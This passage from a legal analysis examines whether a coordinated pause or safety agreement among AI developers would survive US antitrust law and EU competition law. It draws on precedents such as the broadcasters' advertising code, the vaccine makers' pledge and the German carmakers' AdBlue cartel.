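The National Association of Broadcasters had a more public-spirited television code, dating from 1952, that limited how much advertising viewers had to watch. Stations affiliated with a network could show at most nine and a half minutes of commercials per hour in prime time, and could interrupt programs only four times an hour. The code also prohibited advertising two or more products in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds. In 1978, over 65% of commercial stations subscribed to the code, and they accounted for about 85% of viewing.

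The Justice Department sued in 1979, arguing that the code restricted the supply of advertising time and so raised its price. In *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (1982), Judge Harold Greene held that only the third rule was illegal per se. Under that rule, a small company with two products to advertise had to buy 60 seconds when it might have wanted 30, and on a popular program the extra time could cost more than $100,000.

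Greene refused to condemn the limits on minutes and interruptions without a trial, even though they looked like output restrictions. An hour has only 60 minutes, the number of broadcast frequencies is limited, and stations had to serve the public interest to keep their licences. Stations might therefore have shown about the same amount of advertising without the code. He wanted evidence on whether the code reduced supply and raised prices.

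This reasoning gives AI developers a possible way around the per se rule. They could argue that something other than their agreement limits the supply of new models, such as a shortage of chips or a safety review required by the government. If every model had to undergo a 90-day official review, a private agreement to wait 60 days might not delay any releases. But the argument is weaker when the agreement does cause delay, which is what developers who want to slow each other down would need.

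The association also raised three defences that AI developers would probably try.

- It said the code was voluntary. Greene answered that voluntary agreements are still agreements, and that this one had monitoring, hearings and a "Seal of Good Practice" that a station could lose. A seal from the planned AI standards authority could put similar pressure on developers.
- It said the code protected viewers from too much advertising. Greene rejected this defence under *Professional Engineers*.
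- It said government bodies had endorsed the code. Greene found most of the endorsements too general to count. The exception was the Federal Communications Commission, which had said the limits for children's programs were comparable to rules it would have considered making itself. He left the legal effect of that statement for the trial.

The association accepted the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1982) that November, before the trial took place, so nobody knows whether the limits on advertising time would have survived. A regulator's specific endorsement might have helped, but most officials who have praised AI safety cooperation have not offered one.

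### Investors and coal

*Texas v. BlackRock* concerns shareholders rather than producers. In November 2024, Texas and other Republican-led states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, the three largest American managers of index funds. The states claim that the managers used their combined shares in coal companies to push for lower carbon emissions, and that this reduced coal production and raised energy prices. The managers reply that there is no evidence they sought to limit coal output or worked together to make companies cut emissions, according to a news report reposted in Instapundit's *DON'T MESS WITH TEXAS*.

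In May 2025 the Justice Department and the FTC filed a statement supporting the states. Part of the case relies on Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids share purchases that may substantially lessen competition. The section exempts shares bought only as an investment, unless the buyer uses them to reduce competition. In August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle refused to dismiss most of the lawsuit.

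Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. According to Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026), Vanguard also agreed not to use its shares to direct companies' business strategies, threaten to sell shares to influence a company, or nominate directors. It also agreed to give the states documents and witnesses for their case against the other two managers.

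BlackRock and State Street then argued that the link between their investments and household electricity bills "stretches through multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties" (Perera, 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*). The court narrowed the case in November but let Iowa and Nebraska continue to sue on behalf of residents who buy electricity (Jarvis, 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*). No court has yet found that the managers agreed to reduce coal output.

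Even so, the BlackRock case suggests that antitrust law could also constrain investors who try to slow AI development when laboratories cannot. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic and competes with it. If Google used its shares to press Anthropic to delay a model, a plaintiff could cite Section 7 as well as Section 1. An investor that owned shares in several developers and pressed them all to slow down would be in much the same position as BlackRock.

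Michigan accused oil companies of colluding to delay the move to cleaner energy, a charge similar to the one against the carmakers. A court dismissed the case in September 2026 because it was not convinced that the alleged conspiracy had directly caused customers to pay too much (Drugmand, 2026, *Court Nixes Michigan's Novel Antitrust Case Targeting Big Oil*). The *Buist* subscribers may have similar trouble proving their loss.

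### The emissions deal with California

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California's air regulator to make cleaner cars than the Trump administration planned to require. They aimed for an average of about 51 miles per gallon by the 2026 model year.

The Justice Department raised antitrust concerns the next month and demanded information from the companies late that year, BNN Bloomberg reported. It wanted to know whether the four companies had agreed on the outline of the deal among themselves before they approached California, according to PYMNTS. A promise among the four not to sell dirtier cars would have been a private agreement, even if California later approved the terms.

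The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 after failing to find a violation, according to AP's *Feds End CA-Auto Antitrust Probe*. *DOJ Drops Antitrust Probe Against Automakers That Sided With California* (Davenport, 2020) noted that the department published no explanation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called the accusations a sham meant to frighten other carmakers away from the deal. A Justice Department lawyer, John Elias, later told Congress that the department's political leaders had ordered the investigation the day after President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. The decision to investigate is therefore poor evidence of how an impartial official would see such a deal. The failure to find a violation is more informative, because the investigators had a strong incentive to find one.

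California completed the arrangement later in 2020 by signing a separate contract with each carmaker. If it wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models above a certain capability level until an auditor had examined them, it could likewise negotiate with each company separately. The companies could not promise each other that they would sign, but each could insist that the state hold its competitors to the same terms.

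### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Its inspection teams, which include engineers from other utilities, visit each plant, grade it and report privately to its management. Poor grades can raise a plant's insurance premiums and embarrass its chief executive in front of peers.

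Pressure from the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations can be strong. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, not the institute, closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute then blamed senior management in a severe report, and the utility's two top executives soon left.

No antitrust authority seems to have challenged the institute, for several likely reasons. In 1979 most utilities were local monopolies with prices set by state regulators, so they competed for few customers. The institute also helped plants run more reliably, which usually meant they produced more electricity. And each utility had a direct interest in the others' safety, because another accident could have turned the public against all of them.

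The Justice Department has explained why it allowed two smaller nuclear alliances. The first, which it accepted in 1996, had eight members that produced about 7% of American nuclear power and could not share information about prices or marketing, according to the department. In 2012 it declined to challenge seven operators that wanted to share staff, parts and best practices. May (2012), in *U.S. Will Not Challenge Nuclear Power Plant Operator Collaboration*, quotes the department's view that such cooperation could lower costs or increase output. Neither alliance limited how much electricity its members could sell.

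AI safety advocates often suggest the institute as a model, and its inspections would suit AI developers fairly well. Staff from one laboratory could examine a second laboratory's security and report privately to the second laboratory's board. But frontier developers compete for the same customers, so an inspector from Google could learn commercially valuable secrets at OpenAI. AI also has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with the power to shut a developer down. Without one, an AI institute would have to rely on embarrassing developers or ask competitors to enforce a stoppage, which would create the antitrust problem that the utilities avoided.

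Even the nuclear industry may find this system harder to maintain as new competitors arrive. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join the institute.

### The vaccine pledge

The vaccine makers' 2020 promise looks much more like a promise about AI releases. President Trump had repeatedly said a Covid-19 vaccine might be ready before the November election, and many people feared he would push the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) into approving one too early. Dyer's *Covid-19* reported that on 8 September the chief executives of nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, promised to apply for approval or emergency authorization only "after demonstrating safety and efficacy through a Phase 3 clinical study". A Phase 3 study is a large trial, in this case on tens of thousands of people.

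Two days later Barak Orbach (2020), a law professor at the University of Arizona, warned that the pledge might be illegal. The companies were competing to develop a vaccine, and in his view they had agreed to limit that competition. He doubted the benefits would count under the rule of reason, because the pledge was intended to repair public trust in the government's health agencies rather than to improve efficiency. He also thought the antitrust agencies would damage their credibility whether or not they investigated. If they did, they would seem to be doing the President's bidding, and if they did not, they would be relaxing the law to compensate for the FDA's poor reputation.

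In a later essay for Salzburg Global, Orbach compared the pledge with the carmakers' deal. He argued that in both cases competitors had agreed to follow standards that the federal government had chosen to relax. But the pledge was legally riskier in one respect, because the vaccine companies published a joint promise on their own, while the carmakers dealt with a state regulator that could write the terms.

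Neither the Justice Department nor the FTC appears to have commented on the pledge or investigated it. Prosecuting companies for promising to test vaccines properly would have been extremely unpopular during a pandemic. There were also good legal reasons to leave the pledge alone. It did not set a common date, so each company could apply to the FDA as soon as its own trial succeeded. RAPS, a professional association for regulatory staff, pointed out that the wording even left room to apply before the trials had finished. The companies continued to race, and Pfizer and its partner BioNTech applied on 20 November, ten days before Moderna. The FDA would have wanted evidence from large trials anyway, and it is not clear that the pledge delayed any vaccine.

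In a similar pledge, AI developers might promise not to release a model until a large trial shows that it cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. Like the vaccine pledge, this would set no common date, so it would be easier to defend than a six-month pause. But each vaccine company had to convince the FDA that its vaccine was safe and effective, whereas AI developers would have to decide among themselves what counts as passing. A plaintiff would argue that competitors had taken over a decision that belongs to a regulator or to customers.

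### A pause among scientists

Biologists paused some of their own research in the 1970s. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, and some feared that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or that would put DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, into bacteria.

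Historians know of no clear violation of the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace it. They let most of the work resume with safety precautions matched to the estimated danger. A risky experiment might require a sealed laboratory and bacteria too weak to survive outside it. The attendees still wanted a few experiments postponed. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued rules that its grant holders had to follow.

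The scientists jointly decided to stop work, but their decision did not raise an antitrust question comparable to the one an AI pause would raise. The signatories were mostly university researchers who competed for discoveries and grants rather than customers. Their profession alone would not have protected them from antitrust liability, as *Trial Lawyers* showed, but the lawyers in that case were selling their services, while the biologists had almost nothing to sell. Genentech, the first big company built on the technology, was not founded until 1976. Within two years of the letter, the scientists' main funder had also replaced their informal promise with its own rules.

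The pause was also easier to keep than an AI pause would be. It covered a narrow set of experiments for about seven months, and a scientist who broke it would have struggled to publish the results without revealing the breach. The incentives changed quickly once the work became valuable. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified.

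Some AI researchers work at universities and could probably agree to postpone a dangerous experiment as freely as Berg's group did, but they do not train the most capable models. The companies that train those models have customers, investors and revenue to lose, and no public agency pays for most of their research.

### What separated the tolerated from the condemned

| Arrangement | Limit on competitors' output or timing | Role of a regulator | Result |
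|---|---|---|---|
| Carmakers' joint research | Alleged agreement on when to install devices | Encouraged joint research, not delay | Sued; settled |
| Broadcasters' code | Limits on the amount and format of advertising | Commented favorably on some limits | One rule illegal per se; the others settled |
| Fund managers and coal | Alleged pressure to cut output | None | Vanguard settled; two managers still in court |
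| Emissions deal | No private agreement found | California negotiated the terms | Investigation dropped |
| Nuclear institute | None | Could close an unsafe plant | No known challenge |
| Vaccine pledge | A condition for applying, but no date | Decided whether each vaccine was good enough | No known investigation |
| DNA moratorium | Postponed experiments, not sales | Research funder soon wrote the rules | No comparable antitrust question |

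A worthy purpose does not explain how authorities treated coordination. The broadcasters wanted fewer commercials and the fund managers said they wanted a cleaner climate, but both were sued. Politics explains more, especially the timing of the California inquiry, but not why the same administration ignored a vaccine pledge that embarrassed the President. Authorities also scrutinize industries less when it is hard to show that customers paid more or waited longer.

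The most consistent difference among these cases is whether competitors took away each other's freedom to decide output or timing. The Justice Department alleged that the carmakers did this with their veto. The nuclear utilities did not, and investigators could not show that the four carmakers did so in 2019. The vaccine pledge is harder to classify. The companies did restrict when they could apply, but each company's restriction ended with its own trial, and a regulator judged the evidence. AI developers will probably want to cite the pledge because it is the only one of these arrangements in which direct competitors publicly promised to hold back a new product for safety, but no court has reviewed it.

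A fixed-length AI pause would be more like the carmakers' alleged agreement than the vaccine makers' pledge, because a company with a safe model would still have to wait for its competitors. A pause that ended for each developer once an outside body accepted its test results would be closer to the pledge. If no government body filled that role, the developers would have to choose the reviewer themselves.

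## European competition law

Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits much the same agreements as Section 1. The main difference is that companies may defend even a serious restriction by proving that it meets four conditions, including a benefit to consumers. Developers who agreed to slow AI development could therefore make arguments in Europe that an American court applying the per se rule would refuse to hear.

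| Step | Article 101 | Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint conduct | An agreement, a trade association's decision or a concerted practice | A contract, combination or conspiracy |
| Conduct harmful by its nature | Restriction by object | Per se rule |
| Other conduct | Restriction by effect | Rule of reason |
| Justification | Four conditions, open to every agreement | Benefits to competition, and none under the per se rule |
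| Penalties | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover; customers can claim their actual loss | Criminal penalties, injunctions and treble damages |

### Agreements and concerted practices

An agreement under Article 101 can be informal, as it can under US law. The article also covers decisions by trade associations, so the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could break the law through its own recommendations.

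A concerted practice is looser than an agreement. In *ICI v Commission* (1972), a case about dye makers that had raised their prices at almost the same time, the European Court of Justice defined it as coordination that "knowingly substitutes practical cooperation" between companies for the risks of competition. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), Dutch mobile phone operators had met once and discussed cutting what they paid to dealers. The Court held that a single meeting could amount to a concerted practice. It also let authorities presume that a company that stays in the market afterwards uses what it heard.

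Suppose OpenAI told Anthropic privately that it would postpone its next training run until March, and Anthropic listened but promised nothing. The Commission could presume that Anthropic took the date into account when planning its own work. Anthropic would have to disprove this, perhaps by showing that it objected at once. An American plaintiff would need more evidence of an agreement.

Public statements are harder to classify. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the Court rejected most of a case against pulp producers who had announced their prices in advance, because collusion was not the only plausible explanation. In 2016, however, fourteen container shipping lines changed how they announced price increases after the Commission objected that the announcements might help them coordinate. The Commission did not decide whether they had broken the law.

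The essay and replies of 12 September 2026 contained no dates or limits on training, so on their own they would make a weak case under European competition law. The Commission would be more interested in the private talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, compared the companies' work together to safety cooperation among airlines. The comparison is fair as long as the three companies do not discuss their schedules.

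### Restriction by object or effect

Article 101(1) covers cooperation between actual or potential competitors that has the object or effect of restricting competition (Czapracka, Harjula and colleagues, 2023, *The New EU Horizontal Cooperation Antitrust Rules*). A restriction by object is harmful enough by its nature that nobody has to prove its effects. Unlike Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the treaty gives examples, including agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement to pause training more capable models limits technical development almost by definition.

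An agreement can be a restriction by object even if its parties have good intentions. In *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), Ireland's main beef processors thought their industry had too many plants. They planned to cut capacity by about a quarter, with the companies that stayed paying the others to leave. The Court held that this was a restriction by object even if the processors were also pursuing legitimate aims.

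An agreement between AI developers to stop briefly after a failed safety test would have a better chance of avoiding classification as a restriction by object, because a court has to consider the economic and legal context before classifying a restriction that way. If the agreement avoided that classification, an authority would have to examine its effects. The factors in Conventus Law's summary include how much of the market the agreement covers, what sensitive information the parties exchange, and whether output, quality or innovation falls appreciably. A general pause by the leading developers would fare badly on most of these factors.

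European courts have sometimes upheld professional rules that serve a public interest. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice accepted a Dutch ban on partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the bar could reasonably think the ban protected clients. But in *European Superleague Company* (2023), the Court confirmed that this reasoning cannot justify a restriction by object.

The closest European counterpart to *Professional Engineers* is a 2014 case about Italian road haulage. A body made up mainly of industry representatives had set minimum charges, which were defended on the grounds that hauliers who were paid too little would drive dangerously. The American court had refused to consider whether competition made engineering less safe. The European court did consider road safety, but found that nobody had shown the minimum charges improved it and that existing limits on driving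 hours addressed the danger more directly. A developer defending a pause in Europe could therefore argue that it improved safety, but would need evidence that the pause itself made people safer.

### The four conditions of Article 101(3)

A restrictive agreement is lawful if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
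2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. It restricts competition no more than the benefit requires.
4. It does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

The companies must prove this. Since 2004 they have also had to judge in advance whether they qualify, because the Commission no longer approves agreements one by one.

The most encouraging precedent for AI developers is an agreement between washing machine manufacturers. In the late 1990s, companies with more than 90% of European sales agreed to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient models. This took products off the market and made the cheapest machines more expensive. The Commission allowed it in 1999 because buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills. It also estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost.

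The Dutch competition authority took a less favorable view in 2013 of a plan to close five old coal power stations. It estimated that higher electricity prices would cost consumers about €75 million a year, against roughly €30 million of benefits from cleaner air. It counted no benefit from lower carbon emissions, because under the EU's emissions trading system other polluters could use the permits that the power stations no longer needed. The same objection applies to an AI pause if a developer outside the agreement keeps training, because some of the danger might move to that developer.

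In the hypothetical six-month pause by Alder, Birch and Cedar, each subscriber lost $6 worth of improvements. If the pause also reduced the probability of a disaster costing each subscriber $10,000 by 0.1 percentage points, that reduction would be worth $10 to each of them, more than they lost. An American court following *Professional Engineers* would probably not consider this argument. A European court would, but it would ask how the 0.1-point figure was derived. The Dutch authority could use established estimates of the cost of air pollution, but nobody has comparable data for AI disasters.

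The third condition would be at least as hard to meet, because Birch and Cedar had to stop even though their models had passed. The fourth may be easier to meet than it sounds, because the three laboratories would still compete for customers with their existing models.

The Commission's block exemption for joint research spares companies this analysis if they stay within set limits. Competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, and the exemption does not cover most agreements to limit output. Authorities can withdraw the exemption from a research agreement that substantially restricts competition in innovation, according to EU Monitor's *Questions and Answers on adoption of the new Horizontal Block Exemption Regulations*.

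### Hua and Belfield's study

The fullest study of AI cooperation under Article 101 is *AI & Antitrust* (2021), by Shin-Shin Hua, a competition lawyer, and Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risk. They examined fourteen forms of cooperation, two of which would take effect only when AI is much more advanced. One was the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a project close to building AGI, which they call the Assist Clause. The other was the Windfall Clause, under which a developer would share out extraordinary profits. The others could start immediately, and included agreements between competitors, mutual monitoring, information exchange, common standards and mergers.

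Hua and Belfield devote most of their legal analysis to the Assist Clause, information exchange and standards. The Assist Clause is an obvious problem because, as they point out, it could require a company to effectively shut down. The Irish beef processors also planned for some companies to leave the market, paid by their competitors, and the Court was not persuaded by their reasons. The Windfall Clause, which Hua and Belfield cover in only a few pages, seems much safer because a company that gives away profits can still develop and sell whatever it likes.

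They think that none of the fourteen forms of cooperation should raise serious concerns if companies structure it carefully. They advise companies to design the cooperation so that it falls outside Article 101(1) or, failing that, to make sure that its benefits satisfy Article 101(3). Companies should also check the separate rules on mergers and on abuse of a dominant position. This advice is sensible for a testing project, which companies can redesign without losing its purpose, but it helps less with a joint pause, whose purpose is to restrict development.

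### The carmakers' emissions case

The Commission's 2021 decision against German carmakers is the nearest European precedent for an agreement on how far to develop a technology.

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Carmakers can remove most of these gases by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue generally makes the exhaust cleaner, but the driver has to refill the tank more often. For example, a 16-litre tank lasts 16,000 kilometres if the car uses one litre per 1,000 kilometres, but only 8,000 if it uses two. A carmaker that wants cleaner exhaust without annoying its customers therefore needs a bigger tank.

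EU law set minimum standards for emissions. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, met regularly to discuss emissions-cleaning technology. They coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance between refills, and exchanged estimates of average consumption, so each company knew that its rivals would not try to win customers with a much cleaner car. The Commission, quoted by DieselNet, said they had colluded "to avoid competition on cleaning better than what is required by law". It did not need a signed promise to do only the legal minimum, because coordinating tank sizes had much the same effect.

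The Commission inspected the companies in 2017 and sent them its formal objections in April 2019. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. Volkswagen applied for leniency and BMW settled, according to Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission* (2021). Together they paid €875,189,000. Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021) notes that the Commission had never before fined companies solely for restricting technical development. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because the case was novel.

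BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* (2021) gives a more favourable account, saying that the Commission had dropped most of its charges and that the talks had not influenced BMW's products. The first claim is fair, since the original objections also covered particle filters for petrol cars and went back to 2006. The second would have been a weak defence, because the Commission does not have to prove the effects of a restriction by object. All the companies admitted taking part, according to Bristows' *European Commission requires diesel car makers to clean up their act* (2021).

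#### What the carmakers could do together

On the day of the decision, the head of the Commission's competition department wrote to the companies about eight other kinds of cooperation, explaining why he saw no reason to investigate each one further. His letter (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021) states the department's view and is not a formal decision, but it is unusually useful for AI developers.

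| What the carmakers did together | Why the department did not object | A possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Developed software to control AdBlue doses | Each company adapted it to its own cars | Shared monitoring software that each developer configures |
| Concentrated joint work on one type of exhaust cleaning | Each could still develop and sell other types | Joint research on one safety technique |
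| Standardised the filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump | A common format for incident reports |
| Wrote specifications for some parts | These were minimums that each could exceed | Minimum security requirements |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could supply every diesel car with the system | Common standards for test data |
| Discussed warnings to refill the tank | Warnings did not seem to influence which car people bought | Common warnings to users |
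| Discussed where drivers would buy AdBlue | They shared only anonymous, combined data on demand | A combined forecast of demand for auditors |
| Prepared a joint position on future laws | They could not use it to coordinate their business | Joint lobbying for AI legislation |

The carmakers could lawfully agree on a minimum level of performance that each was free to exceed, but not on a limit to how well their cars performed. AI developers could likewise agree on minimum safeguards. Each developer could also lawfully decide alone to do no more than the EU's code of practice requires, but an agreement between developers to do so would be unlawful for the same reason as the carmakers' limit.

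#### Holding back safety and holding back capability

If Google and OpenAI agreed not to use a monitor for rogue agents until the law required it, their conduct would be almost identical to the German carmakers' and close to what the US Justice Department alleged against American carmakers in 1969. Customers would lose the chance to choose a safer model, and the public would face more risk.

If the two companies agreed not to train a model above a certain level of capability, they would still limit technical development and customer choice, which were the Commission's main objections to the carmakers' conduct. The Commission could plausibly call such an agreement a restriction by object as well.

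The two agreements differ most under Article 101(3). The carmakers could hardly claim that smaller AdBlue tanks benefited the public enough to justify more pollution. Developers who held back capability could claim that they were preventing a disaster and gaining time to make the next model both powerful and safe. The carmakers' case makes it easier to prove that a capability limit restricts competition, but it does not decide whether the limit could be justified.

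### Guidance on sustainability agreements

The Commission's 2001 guidelines on cooperation between competitors had a chapter on environmental agreements, which the 2010 version dropped (Little, Berg and colleagues, 2023, *The European Commission's new Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements*). The 2023 guidelines added a broader chapter on sustainability. It covers any cooperation between competitors that pursues a sustainability objective, such as reducing pollution, protecting human rights or improving animal welfare.

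Two parts of the chapter would help AI developers if it applied to them. The first concerns restrictions by object. Slaughter and May explain that if the parties can show that their main aim is sustainability, and this casts reasonable doubt on whether the agreement is harmful by its nature, the authority must assess its actual effects. Developers who paused to repair a specific fault would want the same treatment.

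The second is a "soft safe harbour" for common standards. Competitors may even agree to phase out or withdraw unsustainable products, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Sustainability in the Commission's Revised Horizontal Guidelines*. The standard must meet six conditions:

- The process is transparent and open to all interested competitors.
- Companies that do not want to take part do not have to comply.
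- Participants may go further than the standard requires.
- They exchange no more sensitive information than the standard needs.
- Outsiders can use the standard on fair terms.
- The standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or else the participants have no more than 20% of the market between them.

A common test for biological risk could meet the first five conditions. The sixth is harder to meet. The leading developers together almost certainly have more than 20% of the market, so they would have to show that the test did not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. They might be able to show this if the test delayed a model by a week, but not if it stopped training for six months. A standard that fails a condition loses the safe harbour but is not automatically illegal.

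Conventus Law points out that sustainability agreements usually do more good when they cover more of the market, but wider coverage also takes them over the 20% limit. This conflict is worse for AI, because one developer outside a pause might cause the accident the others were trying to prevent, whereas a carmaker that stays out of an environmental agreement only slightly reduces the agreement's benefit.

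It is doubtful that AI safety counts as sustainability. Developers could argue that preventing a catastrophe protects society at least as much as reducing pollution does, but the sustainability chapter was not written for rogue AI. Colangelo (2024) considers the Commission's approach cautious, so the Commission may not accept a broad reading. However, Article 101(3) can apply to any agreement, whether or not it counts as a sustainability agreement, and the Commission allowed the washing machine agreement long before the chapter existed.

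A column in El Financiero, *Cuando la seguridad en IA se convierte en un problema de competencia* (2026), credits the British academic Grant Murray with drawing the parallel between sustainability and AI safety. It warns that AI developers could make safety promises that are difficult to verify ("safety-washing"), as companies did with climate promises. An authority asked to approve a pause would therefore want independent evidence that the companies were using the time to make their models safer.

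#### Britain's guidance and informal advice

Britain has had its own version of Article 101 since before it left the EU. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance on environmental agreements in October 2023. The guidance is more generous than the Commission's on climate change, because it lets companies count the benefits to everyone in Britain instead of only to people who buy the product. AI developers would need the same rule for a pause, since most of the people it might protect are not their customers. But the guidance covers only environmental agreements, so the CMA would have to extend it to AI.

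Companies can ask the CMA for informal advice on an environmental agreement. The CMA does not expect to fine companies for a plan that they discussed with it openly and that raised no concerns. In 2023 it advised the Fairtrade Foundation on a plan for supermarkets to jointly commit to buying more Fairtrade products. The CMA has not made an equivalent offer for AI safety agreements, although developers could still approach it.

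In the EU, companies can ask the Commission for a guidance letter on a new or unresolved question. They need a real plan, because the Commission does not answer hypothetical questions. Even then, it may refuse to reply. A letter does not bind the courts. In 2025 the Commission issued one to port operators who wanted to cooperate on buying electric equipment.

The European Commission can also move quickly in an emergency. In April 2020 it issued a comfort letter that let drug manufacturers coordinate to avoid shortages of hospital medicines during the Covid-19 pandemic. An AI pause would be a much harder request, because those manufacturers wanted to increase supply. Developers would have a better chance of a favourable letter if they asked about joint testing of unreleased models.

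### What European authorities said in 2026

As of early December 2026, no European competition authority appears to have said whether a coordinated AI slowdown would be lawful. The closest statement came on 17 September, five days after Amodei's essay, when the EU's top antitrust enforcer said that competition in AI mitigates risk (Perlman, 2026, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). The enforcer would therefore probably be skeptical of a pause, but the remark was not a legal ruling.

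The Commission's technology spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered questions about the essay without discussing competition law. He said that the EU favoured innovation that complied with the AI Act, and that companies had to prove their services were safe. He did not know of any approach from Anthropic about pacing, according to Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*.

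Britain's CMA and Germany's competition authority do not seem to have commented on a slowdown either. The CMA's November statement on personal AI agents concerned consumer protection. European antitrust work on AI has mostly been about the power of large companies. For example, *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes EU scrutiny of Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face.

National governments were less reserved. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, said that the leading companies wanted to slow everyone behind them so they could stay ahead. The German government took the warnings seriously but rejected a halt to development, according to stol.it's *Europa beurteilt US-Warnungen vor KI-Apokalypse skeptisch*. The French developer Mistral also accused established companies of using the situation to strengthen their position.

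Lescure's suspicion matters legally as well as politically. Huijts's *Pacing Frontier AI Models* argues that carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful if they do not stop competitors from entering the market or growing. A pause at a fixed level of capability might pass that test if Mistral could keep training until it reached that level. The pause would be much harder to defend if it also stopped smaller developers from advancing, or if the leading developers persuaded cloud companies not to rent computing power to anyone who refused to join.

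Huijts also argues that the AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a product reaches the market. If he is right, developers who paused training together could not claim that EU law had required it.

### An American agreement with European customers

Alder, Birch and Cedar could break EU law even if they signed their contract in California and trained their models in Texas. In its 1988 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the Court held that foreign producers who fixed prices abroad were subject to EU competition law because they carried out the agreement by selling in Europe. In *Intel v Commission* (2017), it confirmed that EU law also covers foreign conduct with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU.

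A training pause would affect European and American subscribers at the same time. The laboratories could exempt Europe from an agreement about release dates, but not from an agreement not to train the model. Britain could open its own case, since it no longer relies on the Commission.

The maximum EU fine is 10% of worldwide turnover. Cedar has 5 million subscribers who each pay $240 a year, so its turnover is $1.2 billion and its maximum fine would be $120 million. Google's maximum would normally depend on the revenue of its whole corporate group, including search advertising, even though the pause concerned only AI models. European customers could also sue for their actual losses.

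The Commission's leniency program would also make a secret pause unstable. The first participant to report a cartel can avoid a fine, as Daimler did. If Cedar suspected Alder of cheating, it could resume training and report the other two to the Commission.

An American antitrust waiver that merely permitted a pause would not protect developers from EU competition law, so they would need European approval too. Some of the producers in the 1988 *Wood Pulp* case belonged to an American export association that a US statute exempted from antitrust law, and they argued that the EU should respect the exemption. The Court replied that the statute allowed such export cartels but did not require them, so the companies could obey both sets of laws by not forming one. Developers would have a much stronger defence if American law ordered each of them to stop.

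## Guidance, waivers and exemptions

No federal official has a general power to grant an antitrust "waiver", though people who want AI developers to slow down together often ask the US government for one. Narrower instruments exist, and they differ mainly in whose lawsuits they can stop.

| Instrument | Who grants it | Whom it binds | How long it takes | Could it cover a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
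| Policy statement | The Justice Department and the FTC | Nobody, though the agencies normally follow it | Months or years | It could describe one, but not legalise it |
| Business review letter or FTC advisory opinion | One agency, for one plan | That agency, loosely | Usually months; days in an emergency | Unlikely |
| Voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act | The President or a delegated official, with the Attorney General's approval | Federal and state enforcers and private plaintiffs | About five months in 2020 | Possibly |
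| Statutory exemption | Congress | Whoever Congress chooses, including customers and states | Three months to several years | Yes, if the text allows it |
| Mandatory slowdown | Congress, or an agency it empowers | The developers themselves | As long as the law takes to pass, then days for an order | Yes |

### Why the agencies cannot waive the law

The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to bring a case, but they cannot waive anyone else's right to sue. Informal government approval did not protect the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*.

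An agency can grant antitrust immunity only where Congress has authorized it to. The Department of Transportation, for example, can exempt alliances between American and foreign airlines, which may then set fares and schedules together. No such statute exists for AI. Amodei asked officials for a narrow waiver for safety conversations, which the antitrust agencies could provide only in part.

A state might also be able to shield coordination from antitrust law. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California program that limited how many raisins growers could sell on the open market, although at least 90% of the crop left the state. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not restrain a state's own regulation. Later cases added that the state must clearly intend to displace competition and that its officials must actively supervise the companies. California could in principle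 limit large training runs through a similar program. It would probably face a federal challenge, since a December 2025 executive order required a Justice Department task force to contest state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

### Policy statements and the missing guidelines

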